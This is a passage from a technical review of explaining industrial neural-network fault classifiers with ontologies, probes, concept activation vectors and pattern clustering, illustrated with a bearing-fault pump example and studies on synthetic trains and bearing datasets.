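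Researchers have also used rule learning without an ontology to explain alarms from neural networks in industry. *A Neuro-Symbolic Explainer for Rare Events* (2024) uses an autoencoder, a network that detects anomalies by reconstructing its input, and runs a rule learner alongside it to explain its failure predictions. *Interpretable rules for online failure prediction*, which studies trains in Porto, found that explanations from earlier systems of this kind could be hard to understand because each applied to only a small part of a failure. It proposes simpler rules that cover every detected failure completely.

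### Explanations that must hold for every input

Papi's *Semantic Explanations and Reasoning for Machine Learning Models*, published in March 2026, sets a stricter condition than fidelity, which measures agreement on a sample of inputs. The approach uses mappings to connect formulas over numerical attributes to concepts in an ontology. For P101, one mapping could connect an oil temperature above 55 °C to "pump with warm oil", and another could connect a 90 hertz peak above some limit to "pump with a worn outer race". An explanation is then a query in ontology terms. Its answers must include the recording in question, and the network must give them all the same label.

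For the network that relies on oil temperature, the query "pumps with a worn outer race" fails because it also covers pumps with worn races and cold oil, which the network does not label "bearing fault". The query "pumps with warm oil" succeeds if the network outputs "bearing fault" for every recording above 55 °C. The check would thus have rejected the sentence on P101's screen, even though the race was worn.

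The result still depends on the mappings. If nobody had written a mapping for oil temperature, no query could express what the network responds to, so no explanation would pass the check. The engineer would then know that the vocabulary has a gap. In the same situation, Trepan Reloaded drops the temperature and produces a tree anyway. Other methods prove similar guarantees about a network's output without any ontology.

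Verifying an explanation can take a lot of computation. Papi reports that the problem is coNP-complete. One counterexample is enough to reject a query, but no known method can always confirm a correct one quickly, because the number of combinations to rule out grows exponentially with the number of attributes. The result assumes that every attribute has a finite set of values, so an engineer would have to sort temperatures and vibration levels into bands. The ontology must be in DL-Lite, a family of lightweight description logics, and its ABox, which holds facts about individual objects, must be empty. An explanation therefore can't yet refer to anything the plant has recorded about P101, such as last month's inspection.

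## Reading ontology concepts from a network's activations

A surrogate uses only a network's inputs and outputs. An engineer with a copy of the network can also record the activations of its internal units and ask whether they contain a concept such as "worn outer race". The top-down way to find out is to pick the concept from the ontology, collect recordings with and without it, and train a small classifier to tell them apart from the activations alone. (Concept induction goes the other way, from a unit to a name for what it responds to.)

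De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021), in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, call these classifiers mapping networks. They pass the classifiers' results to a reasoner, which searches for a logical derivation of the original network's output.

### Mapping networks for three train classifiers

The test case is a set of computer-drawn trains against backgrounds made from fragments of other pictures. The wagons vary in number, length and shape, and some contain circles or other geometric figures. Three convolutional networks, each trained on 25,000 images, decide whether a train is of type A, B or C. Each classifies about 99% of 10,000 test images correctly. The networks were trained with the type labels, without the ontology or any labels for the wagons.

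In the ontology, a wagon with a circle inside is a passenger car, and a wagon with only other figures is a freight wagon. These axioms matter most for type B:

```
TypeB ≡ PassengerTrain ⊔ LongFreightTrain
LongFreightTrain ≡ LongTrain ⊓ FreightTrain
```

The sign ⊔ means "or". De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite expect a network to encode the concepts that are relevant to its task, and they define relevance logically. Let T be the TBox, the general axioms. A concept C₁ is relevant to a concept C₂ if there is an ABox A, made up of simple facts or their negations, such that for a new individual x:

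- T and A do not entail C₂(x);
- T and A do entail C₂(x) once C₁(x) is added;
- T, A and C₁(x) do not contradict each other.

For example, LongTrain is relevant to TypeB. If we know only that x is a freight train, we can't infer its type, but if we also learn that it is long, we can infer that it is type B. The third condition is needed because anything follows from a contradiction. A concept is relevant to a network if it is relevant to the concept that the network's output represents.

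This definition depends only on the ontology. In the five-line pump ontology, a worn bearing is relevant to PumpWithBearingFault, but warm oil is not, because no axiom connects it to the fault. An engineer who follows the definition would train a mapping network for worn bearings but not for oil temperature, the input P101's network relies on.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite tried to extract 11 concepts from each of the three networks. Each mapping network had either a single unit or three small layers, and its input was the roughly 10,500 activations in the original network's final, fully connected part. They used 800 labelled images for training, 200 for validation and 1,000 for testing, and averaged the results over 20 repetitions. They did not change the original networks.

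Relevant concepts were generally extracted with the highest accuracy, and "has an open-roof car", which is relevant to none of the three types, could not be extracted from any network. However, "has a long wagon" was harder to extract even though it is relevant to type B. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite attribute this to redundancy, since the network had already learned "long train" and "passenger train". "Long train" is not relevant to type C but was still extractable, because most type C images happen to show long trains. Both explanations are reasonable, but they make the hypothesis hard to refute. The type C exception also matters for industry, because it shows that a correlation in the training data can be enough to make an irrelevant concept extractable.

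A mapping network might also compute a concept that the original network does not represent. Mapping networks are a kind of probe, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that an arbitrarily powerful probe measures only how much information the activations and the concept share. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite have some evidence against this worry. They trained convolutional networks, chosen from 22 designs, to recognise the same concepts directly from images. The much smaller mapping networks were usually more accurate with the same number of labelled examples, so the original networks had already computed much of what was needed to recognise the concepts. Getting higher accuracy from the same number of examples would also help a plant that has only a few confirmed cases of a worn race.

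To see what the mapping networks responded to, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite moved a grey square across 100 images and recorded the outputs of 12 mapping networks, which gave 1,200 maps. The output for "has a passenger car" dropped when the square covered the wagon with the circle. In a picture with two long wagons, the output for "has a long wagon" dropped only when the square partly covered both. They judged by eye that the maps made sense for 94% of the images, which is a measure of plausibility. The maps show which parts of a picture affected the mapping networks' outputs, but not which parts affected the train classifier's output.

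They also looked for smaller sets of activations. Their procedure starts at the output and works back layer by layer, repeatedly dropping the 20% of activations that contribute least to the mapping network. On average it kept 5% of them, with about the same accuracy. The average hides a wide range:

| Concept | Network | Activations kept | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty train | Type A | 2 of 10,480 | 99.4% | 99.4% |
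| War train | Type A | 4 of 10,480 | 97.2% | 99.3% |
| Mixed train | Type C | 14 of 10,608 | 94.8% | 97.5% |
| Has a freight wagon | Type A | 453 of 10,480 | 93.7% | 92.6% |
| Has a freight wagon | Type B | 2,374 of 10,464 | 96.8% | 96.3% |

Six of the 12 concept-network pairs needed 14 activations or fewer, and the other six needed between 453 and 2,374. The search finds activations from which a concept is easy to read, but the later layers may not use those activations.

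### From extracted concepts to a justification

Suppose the type B network receives an image i₁ and correctly outputs "type B". From the ontology and that output alone, the train could be a passenger train or a long freight train. The mapping networks then report that it is long and a freight train but not a passenger train, so the ABox becomes:

```
LongTrain(i₁)    FreightTrain(i₁)    ¬PassengerTrain(i₁)
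```

The reasoner justifies TypeB(i₁) with the two positive facts and the two axioms shown earlier. Because the train is long and carries freight, it is a long freight train, and every long freight train is type B. If any of these four statements is removed, the conclusion no longer follows. The justification omits the fact that i₁ is not a passenger train because the conclusion does not depend on it.

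For each network, De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite looked for justifications for 1,000 images of the type that the network was trained to identify. An image can have several justifications.

| Network | All correct | Some correct | None correct | No justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 85.5% | 14.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Type B | 94.2% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Type C | 90.6% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

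A justification counted as correct if the mapping networks' output for every concept it used matched the picture. The percentages therefore measure how well the mapping networks describe trains. Scrambling the weights between the classifier's last hidden layer and its output would not change the percentages, because the hidden activations would stay the same. The mapping networks would output the same concepts and the reasoner would find the same justifications, even if the classifier now assigned every train to a different class.

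De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite acknowledge that the justifications are "not necessarily a representation of how neural networks really reach their outputs", and compare them to the reasons people give when asked to explain a choice they have already made. They also expect more problems outside a controlled setting, including extracted concepts that contradict each other.

Related work has the same ambiguity. In *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts*, Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde (2022) reviewed nine papers that connect internal representations to human concepts, and found it unclear whether the goal was to understand the model or to give people explanations they could act on in their own field. A correct explanation of the pump may be enough for a maintenance engineer, but someone deciding whether to trust the network next winter needs to understand how the network works.

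### A worn race that the network ignores

Suppose P101's network has just two units in its last hidden layer. Unit u₁ rises from 0 to 1 as the 90 hertz peak grows from its healthy height to that of a worn outer race. Unit u₂ rises from 0 to 1 as the oil warms from its winter to its summer temperature. The raw score for "bearing fault" is

z₁ = 0.08·u₁ + 2.14·u₂ + c

where c is a constant, and the other three raw scores stay fixed. If c is set so that a worn race and warm oil give an output of 0.60, the formula reproduces the outputs from the earlier example: 0.58 with healthy vibration and 0.15 with cold oil.

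The engineer now trains a mapping network for "worn outer race". It learns to read u₁ and is right on 96% of new recordings, including those with cold oil. For this morning's recording, it adds the fact that P101 has a worn bearing, and the reasoner concludes that P101 is a pump with a bearing fault. The mapping network is accurate, the logic is valid, and B2 is worn. But the original network would have given almost the same output for a healthy bearing, because its output depended mainly on the oil temperature.

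A version of the grey-square check would not catch the problem, because the mapping network's output falls, as it should, when the engineer removes the 90 hertz peak from the recording. To notice the problem, the engineer also has to watch the fault score, which hardly moves during the same edit. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, probes can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the model's output. One remedy is to change the concept in the input and observe the model's output, as the engineer does here.

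The probe can also learn the wrong cue. In the plant's old recordings, worn races and warm oil nearly always occur together, so a mapping network trained on these recordings could read u₂ instead of u₁ and still do well on held-out recordings from the same archive.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how easily a probe can score well by detecting something other than its concept. They trained linear probes for 148 concepts, such as "car" and "horse", on the activations of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, training each one on 50 images with the concept and 50 without. They then trained a second probe for each concept to recognise the first probe's false positives, which were images without the concept. The ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy and the second set 74%, where guessing gives 50%. So probes trained without a single positive example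 of the concept achieved about three quarters of the ordinary probes' improvement over guessing. Visualisations suggest that the "car" probe relied partly on the surroundings, since it also responded to roads and vegetation.

Probes did better when they used the same weights at every position in the image, or when their training included outlines of the object. A vibration probe could likewise use the same weights at every moment of a recording. Sharing weights would not distinguish the effects of race wear from those of oil temperature, so the plant also needs recordings of worn races in cold oil and healthy races in warm oil.

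### Learning the theory from the network

Ferreira, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Looking Inside the Black-Box*, learn the definitions of the train types from the network instead of taking them from the ontology. They still need people to choose the concepts and label examples, and still train a mapping network for each concept. They then run the classifier on a large set of images and give its outputs and those of the mapping networks to a program that searches for logical definitions. The program uses the classifier's answers as positive and negative examples, so if the classifier has learned something odd, the definitions can in principle reflect that.

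Fulde (2023), in a review also titled *Looking Inside the Black-Box*, describes the set-up in detail. Each mapping network was a linear probe trained on 800 images, and only concepts extracted with at least 90% accuracy went into the theory. The search program, DL-Learner, used 3,000 images and an algorithm that prefers short definitions. These are the theories it found most often in 20 runs:

```
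TypeA ≡ WarTrain ⊔ EmptyTrain
TypeB ≡ (FreightTrain ⊓ LongTrain) ⊔ (PassengerTrain ⊓ ¬EmptyTrain)
TypeC ≡ MixedTrain ⊔ RuralTrain
```

The definitions of types A and C are equivalent to those in the dataset's ontology, and the definition of type B is slightly narrower. *Logic Based Explanations for Neural Networks*, a set of slides by Leite, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, gives average fidelities of 99.7%, 98.7% and 99.3% to the three networks. These figures are less impressive than they look, because the networks are about 99% accurate, so the true definitions would match their outputs about as often.

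Fidelity fell when the vocabulary was poor, averaging 72.6% with random sets of five concepts. In one example, the program's best definition of type A was "every train is type A", which has a fidelity of 50%. With the same five concepts, it defined type B as any train that has at least three wagons or is a long freight train, and this definition had a fidelity of 92.5%. It differs from the dataset's definition, under which a train of three empty wagons is not type B. A definition can therefore have a fidelity above 90% without using the right terms.

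Another experiment reveals more about the networks themselves. Ferreira and colleagues added four traffic signals to each image, two at the top and two at the bottom, and trained 50 networks to say whether any signal was on. Each image had a signal on in both pairs or in neither, so a network could solve the task by looking at either pair. When the program learned from the dataset's labels, it always produced the theory that one of the bottom signals is on. When it learned from the mapping networks, 22% of the theories used just the two top signals, 42% just the two bottom ones, and 36% some other combination.

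The dataset's labels cannot produce this variation, so it must come from the networks or the probes' training. It probably arises because a network that uses only the top signals loses information about the bottom ones by its last layers. The bottom signals are then hard to extract, so the program has to build its theory from the top ones. This is the best argument for reading concepts from activations. It works as long as networks discard what they don't use, but the type C network had not discarded "long train". To confirm a top-signal theory, one could switch off only the top signals and see whether the network's answer changes.

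The paper's abstract describes the theories as faithful to the representations the networks have learned, which is a weaker claim than faithfulness to the networks' computation.

Fulde doubts that the results will carry over to real problems. The trains are synthetic and their features nearly discrete, which makes the concepts unusually easy to extract. Fidelity depends heavily on how easily concepts can be extracted. Across training sets of 50 to 1,200 images, its correlation with the mapping networks' accuracy was 0.82. Labelling is also expensive, and in a large network it is hard to know which activations to give the probe. But Fulde names specialised manufacturing as one of the few areas where the method might be practical, because it has a limited number of relevant concepts and experts available to label them.

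### Concept activation vectors

Most research on probing for human concepts uses a simpler tool, the concept activation vector (CAV), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. A CAV is a direction in activation space that points from examples without the concept towards examples with it. The original software trains a linear classifier and takes the direction perpendicular to its boundary. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes a simpler option, which is to subtract the average activations of the comparison examples from those of the concept examples.

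A CAV can also be used to test whether the concept affects the output. Let h(a) be the raw score for a class as a function of the activations a, and v the CAV. The sensitivity for an input is

S = ∇h(a) · v

which says how fast the score rises when the activations move a little in the direction of the concept. The TCAV score (short for "testing with CAVs") is the share of inputs in the class for which S is positive. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, keep the two questions apart: the accuracy of the linear classifier indicates whether the network encodes a concept, and the TCAV score whether it uses the concept for its prediction. Mapping networks address only the question of encoding.

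On P101, the answer depends on the recordings chosen for comparison. Suppose the concept examples are pumps with worn outer races and warm oil, so that both units average 1. The engineer computes the CAV by subtracting averages and can choose among three sets of healthy pumps:

| Healthy pumps for comparison | Average (u₁, u₂) | CAV | Sensitivity S | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded in winter | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 2.22 | 1 |
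| Recorded with equally warm oil | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.08 | 1 |
| Recorded in a heatwave | (0, 1.5) | (1, −0.5) | −0.99 | 0 |

The raw score is a weighted sum, so S is the same for every recording and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. With the winter pumps, the test attributes the effect of the oil to the worn race. With the heatwave pumps, it suggests that a worn race makes the network less likely to output "bearing fault". Only the pumps with equally warm oil isolate the effect of the race, and they give the correct sensitivity, a tiny 0.08. The TCAV score is still 1 because it uses only the sign of the sensitivity.

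Using only the sign also makes the score unstable. A CAV comes from a finite sample, so each rerun gives a slightly different direction. Schnoor and colleagues explain that if the true sensitivity is near zero, this variation can flip the sign of the estimate. More examples make the CAV more precise, but the sign for a neutral concept remains random. They propose replacing the sign with a smooth function, Φ(α·S), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α sets how steep it is. With α = 1, the three rows of the table score 0.99, 0.53 and 0.16, where 0.5 means no influence. They also derive a value of α for which, under their assumptions, the score is a calibrated probability that the concept raises the output. They advise against the usual practice of splitting the examples among many CAVs and averaging the results, since one CAV from all the examples can do as well or better.

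P101's engineer would learn from the smooth score that the effect of the race is negligible, provided the comparison pumps had equally warm oil. The score cannot correct for a bad choice of pumps, as the winter set's 0.99 shows.

### How the scores can be manipulated

Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Concept Activation Vectors* that a CAV can depend strongly on the rather arbitrary choice of examples without the concept, which earlier work had largely overlooked. Someone who wants a particular result can exploit this freedom. Their attack sets a desired sign for each class, then searches for a vector that gives as many inputs as possible a sensitivity of that sign, which drives the TCAV score towards 0 or 1. They demonstrated it on ResNet-18, a small image classifier. The attack doesn't change the classifier, so no test of the classifier's accuracy would reveal the manipulation.

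In an example from *GCAV* (2025), an attack raised the TCAV score for the concept "dotted" in the image classifier GoogleNet from 0.52, which is close to neutral, to 0.96 at the layer under attack. The average over layers rose from 0.46 to 0.75, or by about 62%. The GCAV method, which combines the CAVs from different layers into one, limited the rise in the average to about 43%, which is still too large for an audit.

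A plant that buys a diagnosis network risks getting a TCAV score of 0.96 for "worn outer race" from a supplier who doesn't say which recordings served as the comparison. The supplier may have used winter recordings of healthy pumps simply because they were the easiest to find, with no intent to mislead. The plant should ask for the comparison recordings and recompute the score with a set of its own.

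One CAV may not be enough, even without an attack. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) reports that CAVs can be inconsistent between layers, entangled with other concepts, and dependent on where in the input the concept appears. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested the concept "dog" on ResNet50, which distinguishes over a hundred breeds. At most layers, the breeds scored about 0.7, clearly higher than other classes, but at several late layers their scores were not clearly higher.

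An engineer who suspects a shortcut can use CAVs to look for it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) trains the CAV on the suspected confounder instead of the intended concept. For P101 this would be a CAV for warm oil, computed from pumps that differ only in oil temperature. This CAV's sensitivity is 2.14, about 27 times that of the race. The engineer has to think of oil temperature first, and an ontology that lists only parts and faults doesn't include it.

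### Vibration concepts and other machine data

Almost all of this evidence comes from images. The clearest industrial application is *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts* (2023), which applies TCAV to a network that detects bearing faults from raw vibration signals. Unlike photographs of stripes, recordings labelled with vibration concepts are not readily available, so the paper uses engineering knowledge to simulate signals with a chosen property.

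For P101, an engineer could generate a train of impacts at 90 hertz and compare the network's activations for this signal with those for a similar signal without the impacts. The two signals would differ only in the impacts, so season and oil temperature could not affect the CAV. However, the way a network trained on real pumps responds to a clean synthetic signal may not reliably indicate how it behaves in the plant. The paper reports that vibration concepts gave intuitive insights, but warns that the method's assumptions need careful validation first, including the assumption that a linear boundary in the activations can separate the concepts.

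As of December 2026, there seems to be no later study that applies CAVs or mapping networks to data from working machines. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues included an artificial time series, a sine wave with a trend and noise, and trained CAVs for concepts such as high frequency. That series is closer to a vibration signal than a picture of a zebra is, but it lacks the correlations that make plant data easy to misinterpret. *C-SHAP for time series* (2025) includes a predictive-maintenance task and measures how much a signal's trend contributes to a network's prediction, but it gets its concepts by decomposing the input signal rather than by probing the activations. No one has yet published a test on a real pump of the full chain from vibration recording to mapping network to ontology to justification, so the rate of 85–94% of images with fully correct justifications has been shown only for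 drawings of trains.

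## Finding the patterns a network has learned and naming them

A mapping network can detect only a concept that somebody chose beforehand. Bottom-up methods instead find patterns that recur in the activations, which an engineer or a reasoner then names. On P101, such a method could find a pattern for oil temperature without anyone suspecting it in advance, but somebody would still have to recognise what the pattern represented.

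### Clustering the activations

Two methods from RWTH Aachen University do this for convolutional networks that classify time series, such as vibration recordings. Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe introduced the first in *Concept Extraction for Time Series with ECLAD-ts* (2025). Their second, *CENDRe* (2026), keeps the first method's starting point but replaces most of the later steps.

A convolutional network slides small filters along a recording, so each layer has a set of activations for every time step. Both methods take the activations of several layers at one time step and join them into one long list of numbers, called the descriptor of that time step. If a layer has fewer time steps than the others, the methods stretch its activations by interpolation. Time steps that the network encodes similarly have similar descriptors.

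ECLAD-ts sorts the descriptors into groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each item to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. Someone has to choose that number, and Holzapfel and colleagues tried 3, 5, 10, 15 and 20 before picking one by looking at the results. Both papers call a group a concept, but at this stage it is a numbered pattern without an engineering name.

CENDRe chooses the number itself, in two stages. It first uses k-means to compress all the descriptors into 50 small clusters. A second algorithm then merges the most similar clusters step by step, and CENDRe compares the results with 2 to 10 groups. For each small cluster, let a be its average distance to the other clusters in its group and b its average distance to those in the nearest other group. Its silhouette is

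s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, s is 0.75, so the cluster is well inside its group. A value near 0 would put it on the border between two groups. CENDRe chooses the number of groups that gives the highest average silhouette.

### Locating a pattern and scoring its importance

An engineer can't do much with a numbered pattern without seeing where it occurs, so ECLAD-ts marks every time step whose descriptor belongs to that pattern's group. The marks are imprecise because an activation at one time step depends on a long stretch of the recording (343 readings in one of the networks tested).

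CENDRe instead calculates how strongly a pattern is present. It converts the distance between a descriptor and a cluster centre into a similarity, 1/(1 + distance). The presence score is the descriptor's similarity to its own centre minus its average similarity to the other centres. If the descriptor is at distance 1 from its own centre and at distance 4 from every other, the score is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. CENDRe then computes the gradient of the average score with respect to the input, which gives how much the score changes when each reading rises slightly. The positive part of this gradient is the mask, a curve that is high where the recording contributes to the pattern.

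A mask over time is hard to read for a steady hum, so CENDRe can also produce one over frequency. It places a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, and its inverse in front of the network. The two cancel out and leave the network's output unchanged, but the software can now take the gradient between them, frequency by frequency:

m(f) = max(0, ∂(presence) / ∂ log P(f))

Here P(f) is the signal's power at frequency f. A high value at 2,000 Hz means that more power at that frequency would make the pattern more strongly present.

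In the last step, CENDRe calculates the pattern's influence on each class. It multiplies the mask at each frequency by the sensitivity of the class's raw score to that frequency, adds up the products, averages over the recordings and scales the result to between −1 and 1. If the pattern's influence has opposite signs for two classes, it moves their raw scores in opposite directions.

This importance score measures the overlap between a pattern's mask and the frequencies to which the fault label is sensitive. Suppose two groups of units respond to 2,000 Hz, but one determines the label and the other has no effect on it. A pattern made up of the second group would still get a high score, because its mask covers 2,000 Hz.

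For P101, the score could still reveal the shortcut. If the monitoring software gave a convolutional network the oil temperature as a third channel, with the same value at every time step, warm and cold recordings would probably fall into different groups. CENDRe scores each channel separately, so the temperature channel could appear near the top of the list even if no one had suspected it.

### Results on synthetic data

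No one knows for certain which patterns a trained network uses, so Holzapfel and colleagues built datasets with useful patterns they had planted themselves. Nine datasets had squares, triangles or semicircles, each 40 time steps long, hidden in noisy waves of 400 time steps. Six others had extra power in narrow frequency bands of 70–75, 125–130 or 170–175 Hz. They trained 33 networks on each dataset, using 11 random seeds for each of three architectures.

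The evaluation used two measures, both ranging from 0 to 1. For each planted pattern, representation correctness is the share of the best-matching mask that falls on that pattern. Importance correctness is high if the important patterns are also the ones that match planted patterns.

| Method | Representation, shapes | Importance, shapes | Representation, frequencies | Importance, frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
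| CENDRe, silhouette | 0.651 | 0.792 | 0.510 | 0.792 |
| CENDRe, density-based clustering | 0.633 | 0.858 | 0.511 | 0.791 |
| CENDRe, k-means | 0.704 | 0.658 | 0.571 | 0.701 |
| ECLAD-ts | 0.741 | 0.556 | – | – |
| MultiVISION | 0.525 | 0.722 | – | – |

ECLAD-ts located the shapes best on all nine datasets, but its importance scores were the least accurate. Holzapfel and colleagues suggest that the networks used only part of each shape, such as the corners of a square, and that CENDRe's masks mark only that part while ECLAD-ts marks the whole shape. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because the planted shapes are the only reference. ECLAD-ts and the other methods with a fixed number of groups also had an advantage in representation, because the table reports their results for whichever number of groups worked best.

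The frequency figures of about 0.51 are weak evidence, because a mask spread evenly over the whole spectrum would average roughly 0.5. The benchmark counts both the presence and the absence of a frequency band as planted patterns, since a network can learn from either, and an even mask would have about 3% of its mass inside a band and 97% outside it. The individual masks are more convincing. In one example, the mask for one pattern was concentrated in a single high-frequency band, while the same network's masks over time had no readable structure.

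The random seed accounted for 70% of the variation in CENDRe's representation score, while the number of small clusters accounted for only 2%. The method's setup therefore doesn't need much fine-tuning, but a plant that retrains its network should extract the patterns again.

ECLAD-ts has found unexpected patterns. In one of the 2025 experiments, half the recordings had a shape that interrupted the background. A network classified every validation recording correctly, but it relied mainly on the uninterrupted background in the other half. Holzapfel and colleagues also studied force recordings from a sheet-metal press, which a network sorted into normal and faulty runs with 99.7% accuracy. ECLAD-ts found a pattern with high importance on two slopes in the force curve, which experts consider its most informative part. In one misclassified run, the network had encoded a slope typical of one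 class as if it belonged to the other, and a process engineer could inspect that slope directly.

### Patterns in two bearing datasets

Holzapfel and colleagues then applied CENDRe to real vibration data. One dataset comes from Case Western Reserve University's *Bearing Data Center*, where researchers used electrical sparks to cut small defects into the inner race, outer race or balls of motor bearings, then reinstalled the bearings in a test motor. CENDRe's patterns mostly corresponded to single classes. One had a sharp peak near 2,000 Hz at the drive end of the motor and weaker activity near 250 and 1,000 Hz at the fan end. Two others were between 800 and 1,000 Hz.

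The second dataset, from Paderborn University, covers healthy bearings and bearings with inner-race or outer-race damage. Two networks of different design reached 100% validation accuracy, and CENDRe found the same frequency regions in both: a pair of peaks at 600 and 1,300 Hz, and others near 2,000, 3,400 and 10,000 Hz. The regions were distributed differently over the patterns in each network, and some patterns occurred in more than one class.

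The agreement between the two networks suggests that these regions are useful for the task, but not that they reflect the bearing damage. Every damaged bearing at Case Western had also been refitted, and a change in how a bearing sits in its housing can change the vibration. Holzapfel and colleagues did not remove a band from the recordings to see whether the label changed.

### From a frequency band to "outer-race fault"

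The formula that gave 90 Hz for P101 also applies to the Case Western motor. In one set of recordings, its shaft turned at 1,797 revolutions a minute, or 29.95 Hz. The drive-end bearing has nine balls, a ratio of ball diameter to pitch diameter of 0.2034, and a contact angle of zero. A defect on the outer race therefore strikes at

f = (9/2) × 29.95 × (1 − 0.2034) ≈ 107.4 Hz

With a plus sign in the brackets, the formula gives the rate for the inner race, about 162.2 Hz. If a pattern's mask peaked near 107 Hz, an engineer could link it to the outer race with a SWRL rule:

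```
Pattern(?c) ∧ peakFrequency(?c, ?f)
    ∧ swrlb:greaterThan(?f, 105) ∧ swrlb:lessThan(?f, 110)
    → OuterRaceFaultPattern(?c)
```

The rule is valid for one bearing at one speed. If a heavier load slows the shaft to 28.8 Hz, the strike rate falls to 103.2 Hz and the rule no longer fires. The bearing in *Physics-Informed Multimodal Bearing Fault Classification under Variable Operating Conditions using Transfer Learning* (2025) has eight rolling elements, 6.75 mm across on a 28.55 mm pitch diameter, so its strike rate at the original speed would be 91.5 Hz. A better rule would divide the peak frequency by the shaft speed and compare the result with 3.585, the ratio for the original bearing, but the ontology would then need the geometry of every bearing in the plant.

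The recording also has to be long enough to separate nearby frequencies. CENDRe's Case Western excerpts last 0.17 seconds, so their Fourier frequencies are 5.9 Hz apart, and the plots average five neighbouring frequencies, a width of about 29 Hz. The fourth multiple of the shaft speed, 119.8 Hz, is unrelated to the outer race but only 12 Hz above the strike rate, so peaks at the two frequencies would overlap on such a plot.

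Even a clean peak at 107.4 Hz does not prove that the outer race is damaged. *Optimized Spectral Fault Receptive Fields for Diagnosis-Informed Prognosis* (2025) notes that some activity in the fault bands is present throughout a bearing's life. According to *Fault Diagnosis of Rolling Element Bearings with a Spectrum Searching Method* (2015), the Case Western recordings of ball faults also often contain signs of inner-race and outer-race faults. *Attention-embedded Quadratic Network (Qttention) for Effective and Interpretable Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (2022) adds that the ball's own fault frequency is hard to find in these data. The rule could therefore give the name "outer-race fault" to a pattern the network learned from damaged balls.

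The biggest difficulty is that the machine usually doesn't vibrate at the strike rate. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts* explains that each impact makes the connected machine parts ring briefly at high frequencies. A defect that strikes 107.4 times a second may therefore produce a short burst at 2,000 Hz every 9.3 milliseconds, with little power at 107.4 Hz. Vibration analysts use a filter to isolate the ringing, trace its outline, called the envelope, and look for the strike rate in the envelope's spectrum.

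CENDRe's frequency masks refer to the raw signal, and all the bands it found are well above 107 Hz. Holzapfel and colleagues describe some of these bands as characteristic fault frequencies, but they also place the Paderborn bands in the region of structural resonance, where machine parts ring. Resonance is a property of the machine, and a defect on either race can set it off, so a band at 2,000 Hz would justify the name "repeated impacts" at most.

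To name the pattern after the outer race, the engineer would have to show that it depends on bursts 9.3 milliseconds apart, rather than the 6.2 milliseconds expected for the inner race. Holzapfel and colleagues report that the time masks for the Paderborn data line up with the periodic impacts, which is encouraging. CENDRe can also produce masks that cover both time and frequency, but so far they have inspected these only on synthetic data. A direct test would be to change the interval between bursts while keeping them equally loud. If the pattern's presence score stayed the same, the name would be wrong.

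### Concept induction

An engineer naming patterns by hand needs to know the physics of each one. Concept induction passes the naming to a program. The program receives positive and negative examples, facts about each example, and an ontology. It searches the ontology for a class expression, such as "pump with warm oil", that follows from the ontology and the facts for every positive example and for no negative one.

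DL-Learner, the program that found the definitions of the train types, starts with the most general class and makes it more specific step by step, checking each version against the examples. If no expression separates the examples perfectly, it returns approximate ones.

Sarker, Xie and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies*, proposed using DL-Learner to explain neural networks. For their first test they used three photographs of outdoor warehouses as positive examples and three of indoor warehouses as negative ones. The facts were lists of the objects in each picture, linked to SUMO, a general ontology of about 25,000 terms. DL-Learner returned ten expressions, including these:

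```
∃contains.Road
∃contains.Transitway
∀contains.¬Floor
```

The first expression repeats a label from the pictures. "Transitway" appears in none of the lists, but DL-Learner found it because SUMO classifies roads as transitways. The last expression, "contains no floor", makes sense only if every object missing from a list is also missing from the picture, which is the opposite of OWL's open-world assumption.

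Lists made by people are rarely that complete. In another test, DL-Learner separated markets from warehouses and workrooms by the presence of a "sentient agent", although one warehouse picture showed a man driving a forklift, whom nobody had listed. Sarker and colleagues took all the class labels from the dataset and only assumed that a network had produced them, so these tests demonstrate the search but don't explain any actual network.

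The method reached hidden units with Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*. They examined the 64 units in one layer near the output of a network that classifies scenes. For each unit, the positive examples were the images that produced at least 80% of its maximum activation, and the negative ones those that produced at most 20%. The ontology was a hierarchy of about 2 million classes derived from Wikipedia. DL-Learner is too slow for a hierarchy of that size, so they used a faster program, ECII, that searches fewer kinds of expression. ECII ranks expressions by coverage:

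coverage = (positives that E includes + negatives that E excludes) / all examples

Coverage can mislead when strong activations are rare. With 10 positive and 990 negative images, an expression that fits no image has a coverage of 0.99.

Dalal and colleagues therefore tested each name on new images from a Google search. One unit, for which ECII had proposed the name "crosswalk", responded to 88.7% of the new crosswalk pictures and to 28.9% of the pictures found by searching for other names. They confirmed a name if the unit responded to at least 80% of the matching pictures, however often it responded to others. Twenty of the 64 units passed, and for 19 of them the activations were also significantly higher on matching pictures than on the others.

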